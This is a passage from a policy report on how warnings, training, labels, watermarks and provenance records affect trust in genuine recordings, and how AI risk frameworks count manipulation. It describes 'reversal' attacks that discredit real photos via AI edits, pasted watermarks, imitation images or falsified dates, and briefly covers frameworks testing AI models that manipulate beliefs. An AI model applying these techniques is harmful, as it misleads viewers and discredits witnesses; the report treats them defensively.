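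Trust-building tips could reduce errors even if people learned nothing about recognising fakes. If a tip exactly reversed the warning's effect in the worked example, the reader would accept 114 more true items and miss 4 more fakes. But the same tip would be dangerous in an inbox full of scams. It is safer to help people trust particular sources that have earned it. *The Role of News Consumption in (Mis)Information Identification* (Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of 19,037 people in 19 countries, in which people who relied on newspapers were better at telling true claims about the war in Ukraine from false ones. Newspapers may have helped them, or people who judge claims well may prefer newspapers.

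### Training that improves discrimination

People can learn to tell AI-generated images from real ones more accurately. In a test reported in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants at first recognised 42% of AI-generated images and 78% of real ones. After seeing a few examples, they recognised 56% and 82%. Those averages imply that d′, a measure of how well people distinguish the two, rose from about 0.56 to 1.06. In a feed of 50 fake and 950 real images, people with the higher scores would catch about 7 more fakes and reject about 42 fewer real images. A good intervention should reduce both kinds of error, as the examples did here.

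Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans:

- a written list of common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers or impossible reflections
- the same list with an example image for each error
- a timed game in which people clicked on the errors
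- ten images, half real and half fake, with the correct answer after each guess
- a paragraph on how image generators work.

The lessons improved recognition of deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. Unlike the warnings above, most of them gave people something specific to look for or a chance to practise. The researchers also kept each lesson short and non-technical, and they checked how it affected people's judgments of real images as well as fakes.

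Geissler and colleagues counted trust as maintained if any change in accuracy on real images was smaller than five percentage points. That is a sensible standard for an experiment, but a loss of almost five points could still matter in everyday use. In the feed of 1,000 images, a 13-point improvement would catch 6 or 7 more fakes, while a five-point loss would mean rejecting about 47 more real images. An intervention for the general public may need a stricter standard.

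Lessons about visible errors also go out of date. The list in this experiment included extra fingers, the same clue that led people to call Benjamin Netanyahu's genuine press conference a fake in 2026. Someone who learns this clue without learning how rarely it now applies may become more confident but no more accurate. Fake audio is changing quickly too. In one of five experiments in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), people recognised 83% of fake presidential speeches voiced by an actor but only 72% of those with a computer-generated voice.

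Practice alone may not help much. In another of the experiments, participants judged 32 speeches and learned the correct answer after each one. Their accuracy rose by only 0.12 percentage points per speech, or less than four points by the end. But they already got about 86% of the full videos right, so they had less room to improve than people looking at modern AI images.

The largest dispute concerns psychological inoculation. This shows people a weakened example of a misleading technique and explains how it works before they meet the real thing. As Stafford describes, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier inoculation studies in 2023 and found that participants had become more suspicious of all news without getting better at telling true from false. Supporters of inoculation then reanalysed a larger set of their own studies. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis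 of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling true from false without making them more suspicious overall.

The newer analysis is much larger and uses the right measures. But Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so they might share a flaw. For example, if their false items all had obvious signs of manipulation, participants could learn to spot those signs and still miss a plainly written lie. Stafford also cites Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation only increases suspicion. That overstates the case against inoculation, because Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage, not inoculation games. An independent team would need to test the games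 and videos on new material, including AI fakes that show none of the signs participants learned.

### How to report a fake

The findings on warnings and training suggest some practical advice, but researchers have tested only part of it.

| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Describe the limits of a threat as well as its dangers | Tested. It reduced fear, but it did not reliably prevent doubt about true claims |
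| Give the number of people reached and the measured effect | Inference. Hoes and colleagues suggest that a number might help |
| Name the specific fake and correct it | Partly tested. Fact-checks improved judgement in the United States but not in Poland |
| Say what is verified as real | Tested once, on politicians' false denials of written reports |
| Report failed operations as failed | Inference |
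| Teach people with both real and fake examples | Tested. Discrimination improved, but the clues may go out of date |

The best evidence for describing a threat's limits comes from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch. Their balanced article made readers much less worried about disinformation, even though it described the same alarming studies as their other article in almost the same words. A journalist could therefore make readers less worried without leaving out the bad news.

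Readers may have found the balanced article more reassuring than its label suggests. In a pilot test, 150 people rated how big a problem made-up news was according to each article. They gave the alarmist article 6.7 out of 7 and the balanced one 2.2. The main experiment measured people's fears and political attitudes, but not whether they could tell true news from false.

Hoes and colleagues measured how people judged true and false claims, and found that coverage calling misinformation uncommon still made them doubt the true ones more. They suggest that people may need a number, because "not widespread" could mean almost anything to someone who imagines that half the internet is fake. This is plausible but untested. Reassurance can also do other harm. In an American experiment, even a message that misinformation was rare and had no influence lowered satisfaction with democracy.

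Reporters should also explain what a view count includes, because readers may take "two million views" to mean that two million people were fooled. Some people watched twice, many didn't believe the fake, and others saw it only in a fact-check. Reporters should also say whether anyone has measured an effect. If nobody has, "no one knows whether it changed any votes" is more accurate than "it threatened the election" or "it had no effect".

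The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) shows how a headline could change. The word "inundated" makes a claim about quantity without giving one. One of the article's examples is a video from the National Republican Senatorial Committee in which James Talarico, then the Democratic candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, seems to read out his own old social media posts. The words "AI Generated" appear in tiny letters in a corner. A more informative headline and opening about that video might be:

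> **Republican committee uses AI to show Talarico reading his old posts aloud**
>
> James Talarico wrote the posts years ago, but he never recorded this video. A small label in the corner says it is AI-generated.

The new version identifies the fake and its publisher, and separates the real posts from the invented performance. A reader who learns only that the video is fake might conclude that Talarico never wrote the posts. The next sentence should give the number of views and say whether anyone has measured the video's effect. If the story is about a wider trend, it needs a count of such videos and a comparison, such as the number of political ads in the same period.

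No known experiment has tested this rewrite, and it has drawbacks. Fewer people might click on it, and people who worry about misinformation say they are more willing to share alarming headlines. Naming a fake also spreads it to people who had not heard of it. Viewers can think worse of a politician after watching a video they know is fake, so a news outlet could reasonably describe the clip without playing it.

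A warning about a specific kind of fake is more useful than one about fakes in general. Officials are tempted to give general warnings because they often have to speak before the facts are clear. Before the 2024 American election, R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* told voters to look out for fakes about how the election worked, rather than misleading videos about the candidates. A voter who gets a message saying that her polling place has moved can check with the local election office. She doesn't have to decide whether the message looks artificial, and the warning gives her no new reason to doubt a candidate's recorded speech. When officials say that fakes of an event are circulating, they should identify at least some of them and point to footage that they or independent journalists have verified.

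AI companies publish reports on people who misuse their models for propaganda. In these reports, companies should state how many accounts the operation had, how many real people saw its posts, and what happened afterwards. If the operation attracted almost no audience, the title and first paragraph should make that clear, because many readers will see nothing else. Calling it a "sophisticated influence campaign" would help operators who want to seem powerful. But companies should call an operation a failure only when they have evidence of its audience or effects. A low viewer count on one platform may leave out people who saw copies elsewhere.

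The same applies to research on persuasion. "AI shifts voters' opinions by 12 points" is a poor summary of the 2025 chatbot trials, because it leaves out that participants were paid to discuss politics and that most of the effect faded within a month.

Researchers who test warnings should report how people judge both fakes and real items. Pfänder and Altay recommend this as a minimum, and prefer methods such as signal detection theory that measure people's ability to tell real from fake separately from their general tendency to call items real or fake. It would also help to estimate how many real items people would reject in a realistic feed, because a test with equal numbers of real and fake items doesn't show this.

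### Would calmer messages help criminals?

People who hear that AI disinformation has limited reach might become less wary of AI fakes in general, including a phone call from a criminal who has cloned their daughter's voice. This is a serious objection, because fraud can cause large losses even when it rarely succeeds.

In the worked example, the reader wrongly rejected more than 28 true items for each extra fake she caught. That is a bad exchange in a news feed, where she loses accurate information and may never find out. If the items were urgent phone calls asking for money, she could spend five minutes ringing the person back each time she doubted a real call. Twenty-eight such checks would take a little over two hours, while one successful scam might cost her $5,000. A warning can therefore be worthwhile for such calls even if it only changes her response bias.

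The objection is therefore right about fraud, but it doesn't justify alarming people about everything. A bank can warn customers forcefully that criminals clone voices to demand urgent transfers, and tell them to hang up and call back on a number they already have. This advice is better than "don't trust what you hear", because calling back usually reveals whether the request is real. Customers don't need to recognise a synthetic voice, so the advice will still be useful when voice software improves. If the caller really is a relative, calling back delays them by only a few minutes.

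Timing matters as well. If the effects of fraud warnings fade as quickly as those Hoes and colleagues measured, an annual awareness campaign will do little, and a message shown just before a customer sends money should do more. This is an inference from experiments on news, and people may remember a threat to their savings for longer.

Even a warning about one kind of fake might change how people respond to other kinds. Someone who has just learned how easily criminals clone voices might be quicker to dismiss a genuine recording of a politician, and someone who reads a calm article about election fakes might become less careful on the phone. No known experiment has tested either possibility. A bank could send a voice-cloning warning to randomly chosen customers, then compare them with other customers on losses to scams and genuine calls ignored. If some customers from both groups also agreed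 to judge real and fake political recordings, researchers could see whether a warning that protected people from fraud also made them trust real evidence less.

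## Do labels, watermarks and provenance records protect real evidence?

A warning leaves people to judge each item by eye, whereas technical tools can add information about the file itself. This should help people recognize genuine recordings as well as fakes. A valid provenance record protects a genuine recording well, but most genuine recordings have none, and viewers may come to treat a missing record as a sign of fakery.

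### What each tool can show

Watermarks, provenance records and AI detectors answer different questions, and a negative result from any of them leaves a lot open.

| Tool | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The item probably came from an AI system that adds this watermark | Another AI system may have made it, or someone may have removed the watermark |
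| Provenance record | A named signer vouched for this file, and nobody has changed it since | The file may be genuine but unsigned, or it may have lost its record |
| AI detector | The item resembles AI output the software has learned to recognise | A newer AI system may have made it, or someone may have altered it to fool the detector |

A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a clip is real. Suppose 50 clips in every 1,000 are fake, and a checking tool can find a watermark in 30 of the fakes. The other 20 may come from freely available models that anyone can run without adding a watermark. If the tool finds no watermark in a clip, the chance that the clip is real rises from 95% to about 98%.

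Detectors miss some fakes and flag some real clips. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate in a Microsoft report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, that the company's own detectors could be 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tried to evade detection. Suppose such a detector is right about 95% of fake clips and 95% of real ones. Among the same 1,000 clips, it would flag about 48 of the 50 fakes and about 48 of the 950 real clips, so a flagged clip would be as likely to be real as fake.

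Many detectors are worse than that. Young and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 70% of the images that off-the-shelf detectors flagged were really AI-generated, and other research in which deliberate attacks cut the share of deepfakes detected to below 30% in some cases. They also point out that people trust a better detector more, so its remaining errors do more damage. Their main concern is fakes that pass as real, but the same reasoning applies to genuine recordings that a detector flags, such as Netanyahu's café video.

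### How a provenance record works

The leading standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports this standard.

The camera gathers details such as its model and the date and time. It calculates a hash, a short code made from the picture's data that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then signs the details and the hash with a secret key. The record includes a certificate, which lets other people check the signature and see who signed.

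Next, the photographer crops the picture in software that also supports the standard. The software adds the crop to the picture's history, calculates a new hash and signs the new version. If she uses software that does not support the standard, the picture may lose its record or keep one that no longer matches it.

Removing a provenance record takes no skill. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and some social media sites delete attached data when someone uploads a file. Anyone who sees only the resulting copy cannot tell that the camera signed the original.

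To check a picture, a tool looks for a provenance record, confirms that its signature is valid and comes from a signer on an approved list, and compares the hash in the record with one calculated from the picture. If the record is missing, a watermark can sometimes help recover it by carrying a number that leads to a stored copy. But if a site compressed the picture during upload, the hashes still won't match, and the tool cannot confirm that nobody has altered the picture.

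Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints (codes for finding similar-looking files in a database). Only 20 justified high confidence, and all 20 relied on a matching C2PA provenance record. The researchers also assumed that an AI system had made and signed the item on secure online servers, which are easier to protect than a camera in someone's hands.

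Even a valid record does not prove that a picture shows what its caption says. The photographer could have staged the scene or photographed a screen displaying an AI image. The record's details can also be false if someone tampered with the device before it signed them. That risk is high on ordinary computers, whose owners control all the software. Modern phones can reduce it by confirming that nobody has modified the signing software. Young and colleagues say that a conventional camera without an internet connection needs secure hardware to produce a high-confidence record.

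### The cost to recordings without a record

If most genuine recordings came with a record, viewers would have a reason to be more suspicious of the rest. Suppose 5% of a certain kind of clip are fake, fakes never have a valid record, and a share *s* of real clips do. The chance that a clip without a record is real is:

0.95(1 − *s*) / (0.95(1 − *s*) + 0.05)

The top of the fraction is the share of all clips that are real but unsigned, and the bottom is that share plus the share that are fake. The table shows the result for 1,000 clips.

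| Share of real clips with a record | Real clips without one | Fakes without one | Chance that an unsigned clip is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 16% |

As more real clips carry provenance records, a clip without one becomes more likely to be fake, even if the number of fakes stays the same. This effect is small until most people use records, and then it grows quickly. Once about 95% of real clips have a record, a clip without one is more likely to be fake than real.

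Records would still improve viewers' judgement overall. When 90% of real clips have one, viewers can be certain of 855 real clips instead of 95% confident, and they rightly become more suspicious of the fakes. But their confidence in each of the 95 unsigned real clips falls by about 29 percentage points. Those clips also become easier to deny. By the earlier calculation about politicians, a denial would lower a viewer's confidence in such a clip to about 49%, whereas it would lower it only to 90% if nobody used records.

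Some of the people who lose credibility this way have the most important evidence. A witness to an attack may have an old phone that creates no provenance record, or may have sent the video through an app that deletes the record. Others would remove it themselves, because details of the time, place and device could lead the police or an armed group to them. Young and colleagues mention that investigators may need other kinds of evidence in cases involving people who record human rights abuses.

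A viewer can avoid much of this harm by asking how often people in the witness's position use provenance records. Suppose only 5% of genuine clips from a war zone have a record, and 5% of all clips from there are fake. A clip without a record is then still about 95% likely to be real. A viewer who assumed that 90% of genuine clips from the war zone have records, as in the country as a whole, would be only 66% confident. That loss of confidence would be a perception effect caused by a mistaken belief about records, not about fakes.

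When platforms strip records, a missing record is weaker evidence that a clip is fake. Suppose 90% of real clips start with a record, but platforms remove half of the records. An unsigned clip then has a 91% chance of being real, because many real clips have lost their records. A viewer who thinks platforms keep every record would put the chance at only 66%. Stripping also deprives people who signed their clips of the benefit. If platforms stop stripping records, signed recordings will gain credibility, and recordings that never had a record will lose some.

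The calculation assumes that forgers never get a valid signature. If one fake in ten had one, unsigned clips would be 68% likely to be real instead of 66%, and signed clips would still be more than 99% likely to be real. But the few signed fakes could do a lot of damage, because people would have good reason to believe them.

Nobody knows whether viewers will reason this way. Young and colleagues predict that people may become more sceptical of content without a record as records become common, but people might instead ignore missing records, or distrust unsigned clips long before records are common enough to justify it.

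### How labels change belief in true content

Most people will see a label that a platform or publisher has based on a provenance record, not the record itself. Experiments suggest that such labels can reduce belief in accurate content.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the UK. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines as false. The AI label still lowered belief in accurate headlines, and it gave readers no way to identify which ones were accurate.

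The first experiment also tested imperfect labelling. Altay and Gilardi showed some participants labels on every AI-generated headline, while others saw labels on only half of them, or on some human-written headlines as well. These errors matter because no labelling system will catch everything, and a journalist whose work is mislabelled as AI-generated loses credibility.

The second experiment examined why people were sceptical. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant only that AI had improved an article's clarity and style, some read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and some read no definition. Only the last two groups became sceptical, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. People apparently assume that AI did all the work unless told otherwise. Gilardi told a news agency that separating problematic content from unproblematic content would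 make more sense than separating AI content from everything else, according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of label in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, a label saying only that the image was AI-generated reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, while one saying it was manipulated reduced belief by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

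These results show that labels can help against misleading images and that wording matters. Every image in the study was misleading, so it didn't test how labels affect true claims. A charity might illustrate an accurate report on a famine with an AI-generated picture, and an accurate label on the picture could lead people to doubt the famine. Altay and Gilardi's results make this plausible, though they studied headlines rather than images.

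Labels seem to have less effect on arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling participants that an AI or a human expert had written a message did not change how persuasive it was, although most believed the label.

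One explanation for the difference is that readers can judge an argument for themselves, whoever wrote it. To believe a headline or a photograph, they have to accept that something happened, so they have more reason to care where it came from. If that is right, a general "AI-generated" label could make people doubt accurate news while doing little to protect them from a persuasive chatbot.

Displaying provenance records can have a similar side effect. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and the UK social media posts that displayed these records. The displays often made people doubt deceptive images, as intended. But when a display showed that the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants disbelieved honest images too. They mistook a problem with the record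 for a problem with the image. Ordinary editing can break a record, so this mistake could affect many genuine photographs.

### Turning the marks against genuine recordings

People who want to discredit a real recording can exploit the same confusion. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack, which makes authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic.

In their main example, someone uses an AI tool to change a trivial detail in a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI has altered part of the image. A careless checking site then reduces this record to a label such as "AI-generated", and viewers dismiss the whole photograph. The signature is intact and nothing has been forged, but the label misleads viewers because it leaves out how small the change was.

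People can also make real evidence look AI-generated. Someone who knows how a watermark works may be able to add it to a real video, and anyone can paste a visible AI logo onto a real photograph. An attacker can also generate a close imitation of a real picture with AI. When a detector correctly identifies the imitation as AI-generated, the attacker presents that result as proof that the original is fake.

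Dates are also easy to falsify, because many cameras store the time of a photograph as unsigned data that anyone can edit. An altered date can make a photograph of today's bombing look years old. A site that displays that date helps discredit a genuine image, even though the image was never marked as AI-generated.

Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show where an edit occurred and, where possible, a small copy of the original. In the first example, a viewer could see that AI had changed a patch of sky but not the people in the photograph. They also want platforms to keep the full record available for anyone who investigates. The bill analyzed in California Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026) would let platforms offer a record as a separate download, but only in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content.

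These defences only work if people see them. If an attacker circulates a screenshot of an "AI-generated" result, viewers don't see the highlighted edit or the copy of the original. The photographer's best protection is an earlier signed version of the picture, because it shows what the image looked like before the attacker changed it. A witness without a signed original has to rely on other evidence, such as someone else's footage of the same event.

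### Who uses these tools

Some cameras and phones now support provenance records, including Google's Pixel 10, the Leica M11-P, the Nikon Z6 III and two recent Canon models. Most of these are expensive. In 2025, C2PA launched a programme to certify products that meet its standard. Version 2.3 of the standard adds security levels, which let checking tools distinguish well-protected signatures from weak ones.

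Wittenberg and colleagues describe the labels for AI content that Meta, Google and TikTok have introduced. But platforms show provenance information in very different ways, and Young and colleagues say that most files still have no provenance record to check. In the calculation above, *s* is probably still close to zero for most kinds of footage, so a missing record should make almost no difference to anyone's judgement today.

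AI companies have less choice than camera makers, because the law now requires many of them to mark what their systems produce. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the rules that took effect in August 2026 as the first phase of a coordinated effort. The table lists the main duties under the EU AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act.

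| In effect from | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: providers of generative AI | Mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | Tell the audience that the content is artificial, with some exceptions |
| 2 August 2026 | California: providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool |
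| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms | Detect and display standard provenance records, and do not knowingly strip them |
| 1 January 2027 | California: sites that host generative AI systems | Do not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of cameras and phones | Let users add provenance data to what they record with newly made devices |

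In the EU, a company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to TechInformed, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only public authorities can enforce the California law, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), so a witness could not sue under it if a platform removed their provenance record.

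California revised its AI transparency law within two months of the law taking effect. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, extended the law's duties to smaller AI providers and removed the requirement to offer users a visible AI label, but kept the requirement for a hidden one, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) records that the bill's author had warned that visible labels imply that "unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect", whether or not either is true.

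The change may not solve the problem, because from January 2027 large platforms must tell users when a reliable record shows that AI generated or substantially altered an item. Viewers will then see AI labels again, this time from the platform, and may draw the same conclusions about unlabeled content.

SB 1000 reduces one risk to genuine photographs, because providers no longer have to mark minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting colour. The hidden disclosure must also say whether AI created or altered the content, though that distinction will help only if platforms show it to viewers. Using AI to change even a small object would still require a disclosure, so someone could still make such a change to cast doubt on a real photograph.

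The law also requires more than the technology can deliver. Hidden disclosures must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where technically feasible, but Young and colleagues say that skilled attackers can remove even the best hidden watermarks. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the bills signed on 30 September. The ban may deter ordinary users, but it will do little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

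The most important date for real evidence may be 1 January 2027, when California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* starts to forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance records from uploads, where keeping them is technically feasible. More genuine recordings should then keep their original records. But camera makers don't have to offer such records until a year later, and then only on new devices. For some years, signed recordings could be available only to people with recent phones.

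### What a fairer system would look like

A checking tool should not make a missing record sound like a warning. California's *CA AB3211*, a 2024 bill that did not become law, would have required platforms to label content without detectable records as having "unknown provenance". That wording is accurate, but it would have appeared on almost every authentic video online, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that some viewers would have taken it as a reason to disbelieve the video. It would be better to tell viewers how common missing records are.

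Results should also have more grades than "real" and "fake". The table suggests wording for five grades, but no known experiment has tested it.

| What the check finds | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| A valid record from a secure device | Signed by this camera. Nobody has changed the file since. |
| A valid record from a less secure device | Signed, but someone could have changed the details before signing. |
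| A valid record of a small AI edit | Photograph with an AI edit in the marked area. See the original. |
| A record that no longer matches | The file has changed since signing. Ordinary editing or compression can cause this. |
| No record | No record found. Most genuine recordings do not have one. |

The last message is true now but could become false as more people use provenance records, so platforms would have to update it. They could also adapt it to the source, since footage from a region where few phones support the standard should keep the reassuring message longer.

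There is a case against showing so many grades. Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results, because people may trust weaker ones too much, and give the rest to investigators who know how the tools fail. Withholding an uncertain watermark match is sensible, since most viewers could not interpret it. Saying nothing about a missing provenance record works less well, because viewers will notice that some items have a badge and others don't, and they will guess why if the platform doesn't explain.

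Companies should publish how often their tools make mistakes, with separate figures for real and AI-generated items. Their tests should include dark, shaky and heavily compressed phone footage, since disputed evidence often looks like that. Young and colleagues warn that giving users a precise confidence score for each file can help attackers learn to fool a detector. Average error rates reveal much less, so that risk is not a good reason to keep them secret.

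A record that identifies the person filming is useful to a news agency but dangerous to a protester, so privacy determines who can safely sign their footage. SB 1000 generally stops checking tools from revealing personal information without consent, but the person filming also needs protection when the phone creates the record. Microsoft has described ways for signers to use pseudonyms or stay anonymous, and has released a prototype of the most private methods. With these, a phone could prove that its signing software was genuine without revealing whose phone it was. The user should also be able to leave out the exact time and place, which can identify someone as surely as a name.

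A trusted organisation can sign on a witness's behalf. Suppose a woman films soldiers firing on a crowd and sends the original file to a human rights group. The group checks it, removes the details that could identify her, and signs the version it publishes. The record then shows who vouches for the video instead of which camera took it, and viewers can decide how much they trust that group.

Finally, people need a quick way to confirm that disputed footage is real. Even for Netanyahu's café video, the published forensic results took five days, and most witnesses will get far less attention than a prime minister. Platforms could keep the original upload of a disputed video and let accredited journalists and human rights groups compare it with circulating copies. In the flooded street case, the public tool could not confirm the compressed picture because the hashes did not match. An investigator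 with access to the signed original could compare the two and see within minutes whether anything in the scene had changed. The platform should then attach the finding to every copy it can identify, because many people who saw the accusation will never visit a fact-checker's website.

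## How should AI risk assessments count harm done by belief?

A quick check can show that a disputed recording is real, but only after doubt has spread. AI developers and public bodies try to act earlier by assessing what harm an AI model could do. They closely examine direct effects, such as whether a model can change its users' beliefs. Some assessments also mention lost trust, but none of the main ones includes an estimate of the harm caused by people's beliefs about manipulation.

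### What current assessments measure

Google decides how to protect its most advanced models partly by checking whether they have reached a "critical capability level", the point at which a model without added safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes such a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations as people interact with it, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory because the research is at an early stage.

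Someone who never uses the model but stops believing genuine news because of it falls outside this definition. She also falls outside Google DeepMind's (2026) tests, which measure only direct effects. Google DeepMind records participants' attitudes and then randomly assigns them to an AI with explicit instructions to manipulate, an AI without those instructions, or a comparison group with no AI. It then measures their attitudes again, along with their behaviour.

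With a small addition, the same experiments could also measure a perception effect. At the end, the researchers explain to participants what really happened. Half of the participants could judge a set of genuine and fake news items just before this explanation and half just after it, so everyone would still get the explanation. If the second group rejected more of the genuine items, that would show that learning about AI manipulation reduces trust in genuine news.

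The first version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion as a major risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas. Persuasion is not among them, or among the "research categories", which cover possible severe risks that need more study. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI still uses the framework in major decisions. In August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* used the framework to explain why the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a coming model.

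All of OpenAI's measures on persuasion concern what its models and customers do. A politician who falsely calls a real recording an AI fake doesn't need an OpenAI account, so OpenAI wouldn't find him by investigating misuse of its models.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework covers a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. General doubt about recordings would be unlikely to meet all five conditions, since it builds up slowly and began long before AI. It is also hard to measure, but requiring measurability is partly circular, because harm tends to go unmeasured when no one has a reason to measure it.

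Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to dropping persuasion, saying that its inclusion had been one of the best things about the first version and that similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

Regulators in the European Union ask developers to assess harmful manipulation. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

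The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. A false denial can distort beliefs on that scale, but the definition covers only distortion that a model enables. A lawyer could argue that good video models enable false denials by making them plausible, but that would stretch the definition, which focuses on models that help to persuade or deceive people, particularly in long conversations.

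Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The listed examples include democratic processes and false content. Lost trust and false denials aren't listed, but a company could include both under democratic processes. For the four compulsory risks, a company must set its limits mainly by what the model can do, but for other risks it can use different criteria, such as how often people reject genuine recordings.

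Companies are still working out which scenarios to include in their risk assessments. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes how the code's signatories discussed this question, and European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) asks the EU to name concrete threats to elections. Those threats could include false denials that genuine recordings are real.

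The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by independent experts, includes perception effects more clearly. It lists the erosion of public trust in information as a possible harm to society, and adds that deepfakes may make court evidence less reliable. But it does not estimate either harm, and its sections on AI-generated content and manipulation do not mention false denials. Some of its evidence also covers only one kind of error. In one study it cites, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, but the review gives no figure for real videos that people rejected as fake.

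| Assessment | Manipulation by AI | Loss of trust | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Exploratory threshold | Not named | Not named |
| OpenAI's framework | Handled elsewhere | Not a risk category | Not a risk category |
| EU code | Compulsory | Not named, but companies could include it | Not named, but companies could include them |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviewed in detail | Named, not estimated | Not named in the relevant sections |

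A United Nations scientific panel has also begun to assess AI, and it published a *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July. The panel warns that AI-generated content can gradually weaken the "shared reality" on which public trust depends, according to a passage quoted in The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*. The passage again describes the harm without estimating its size.

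### A comparison with invented numbers

An assessor who includes both kinds of effect needs a way to compare them. The simplest is to multiply the number of adults by the share a message reaches and by the share of those people it changes. The example below does this for a fake video and the news coverage of it, in a region with one million adults. All the inputs are invented.

| | Small fake | Widespread fake |
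|---|---|---|
| Adults who see the fake | 50,000 (5%) | 400,000 (40%) |
| Share of them it misleads | 2% | 5% |
| **Direct effects** | **1,000** | **20,000** |
| Adults who see the news coverage | 600,000 (60%) | 600,000 (60%) |
| Share of them who then reject a true report | 2% | 2% |
| **Perception effects** | **12,000** | **12,000** |

The small fake misleads 1,000 people, while the coverage leads 12,000 to reject something true. The widespread fake misleads more people than the coverage does. The two counts are equal when a fake misleads 12,000 people. A fake that reached 5% of adults would have to mislead 24% of the people it reached to match the coverage, but one that reached 40% would have to mislead only 3%.

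Each count should include only people who would have reacted differently without the fake or the coverage. If 30% of the audience would have rejected the true report anyway, and 32% reject it after the coverage, the coverage accounts for two percentage points.

The coverage also does some good. Suppose it reaches 60% of the people the fake misled and convinces half of them that the video was fake. In the first case it corrects 300 people, which is few compared with the 12,000 rejections. In the second case it corrects 6,000 people and leaves 14,000 misled. An assessment that omitted these corrections would make reporting on widespread fakes look more harmful than it is.

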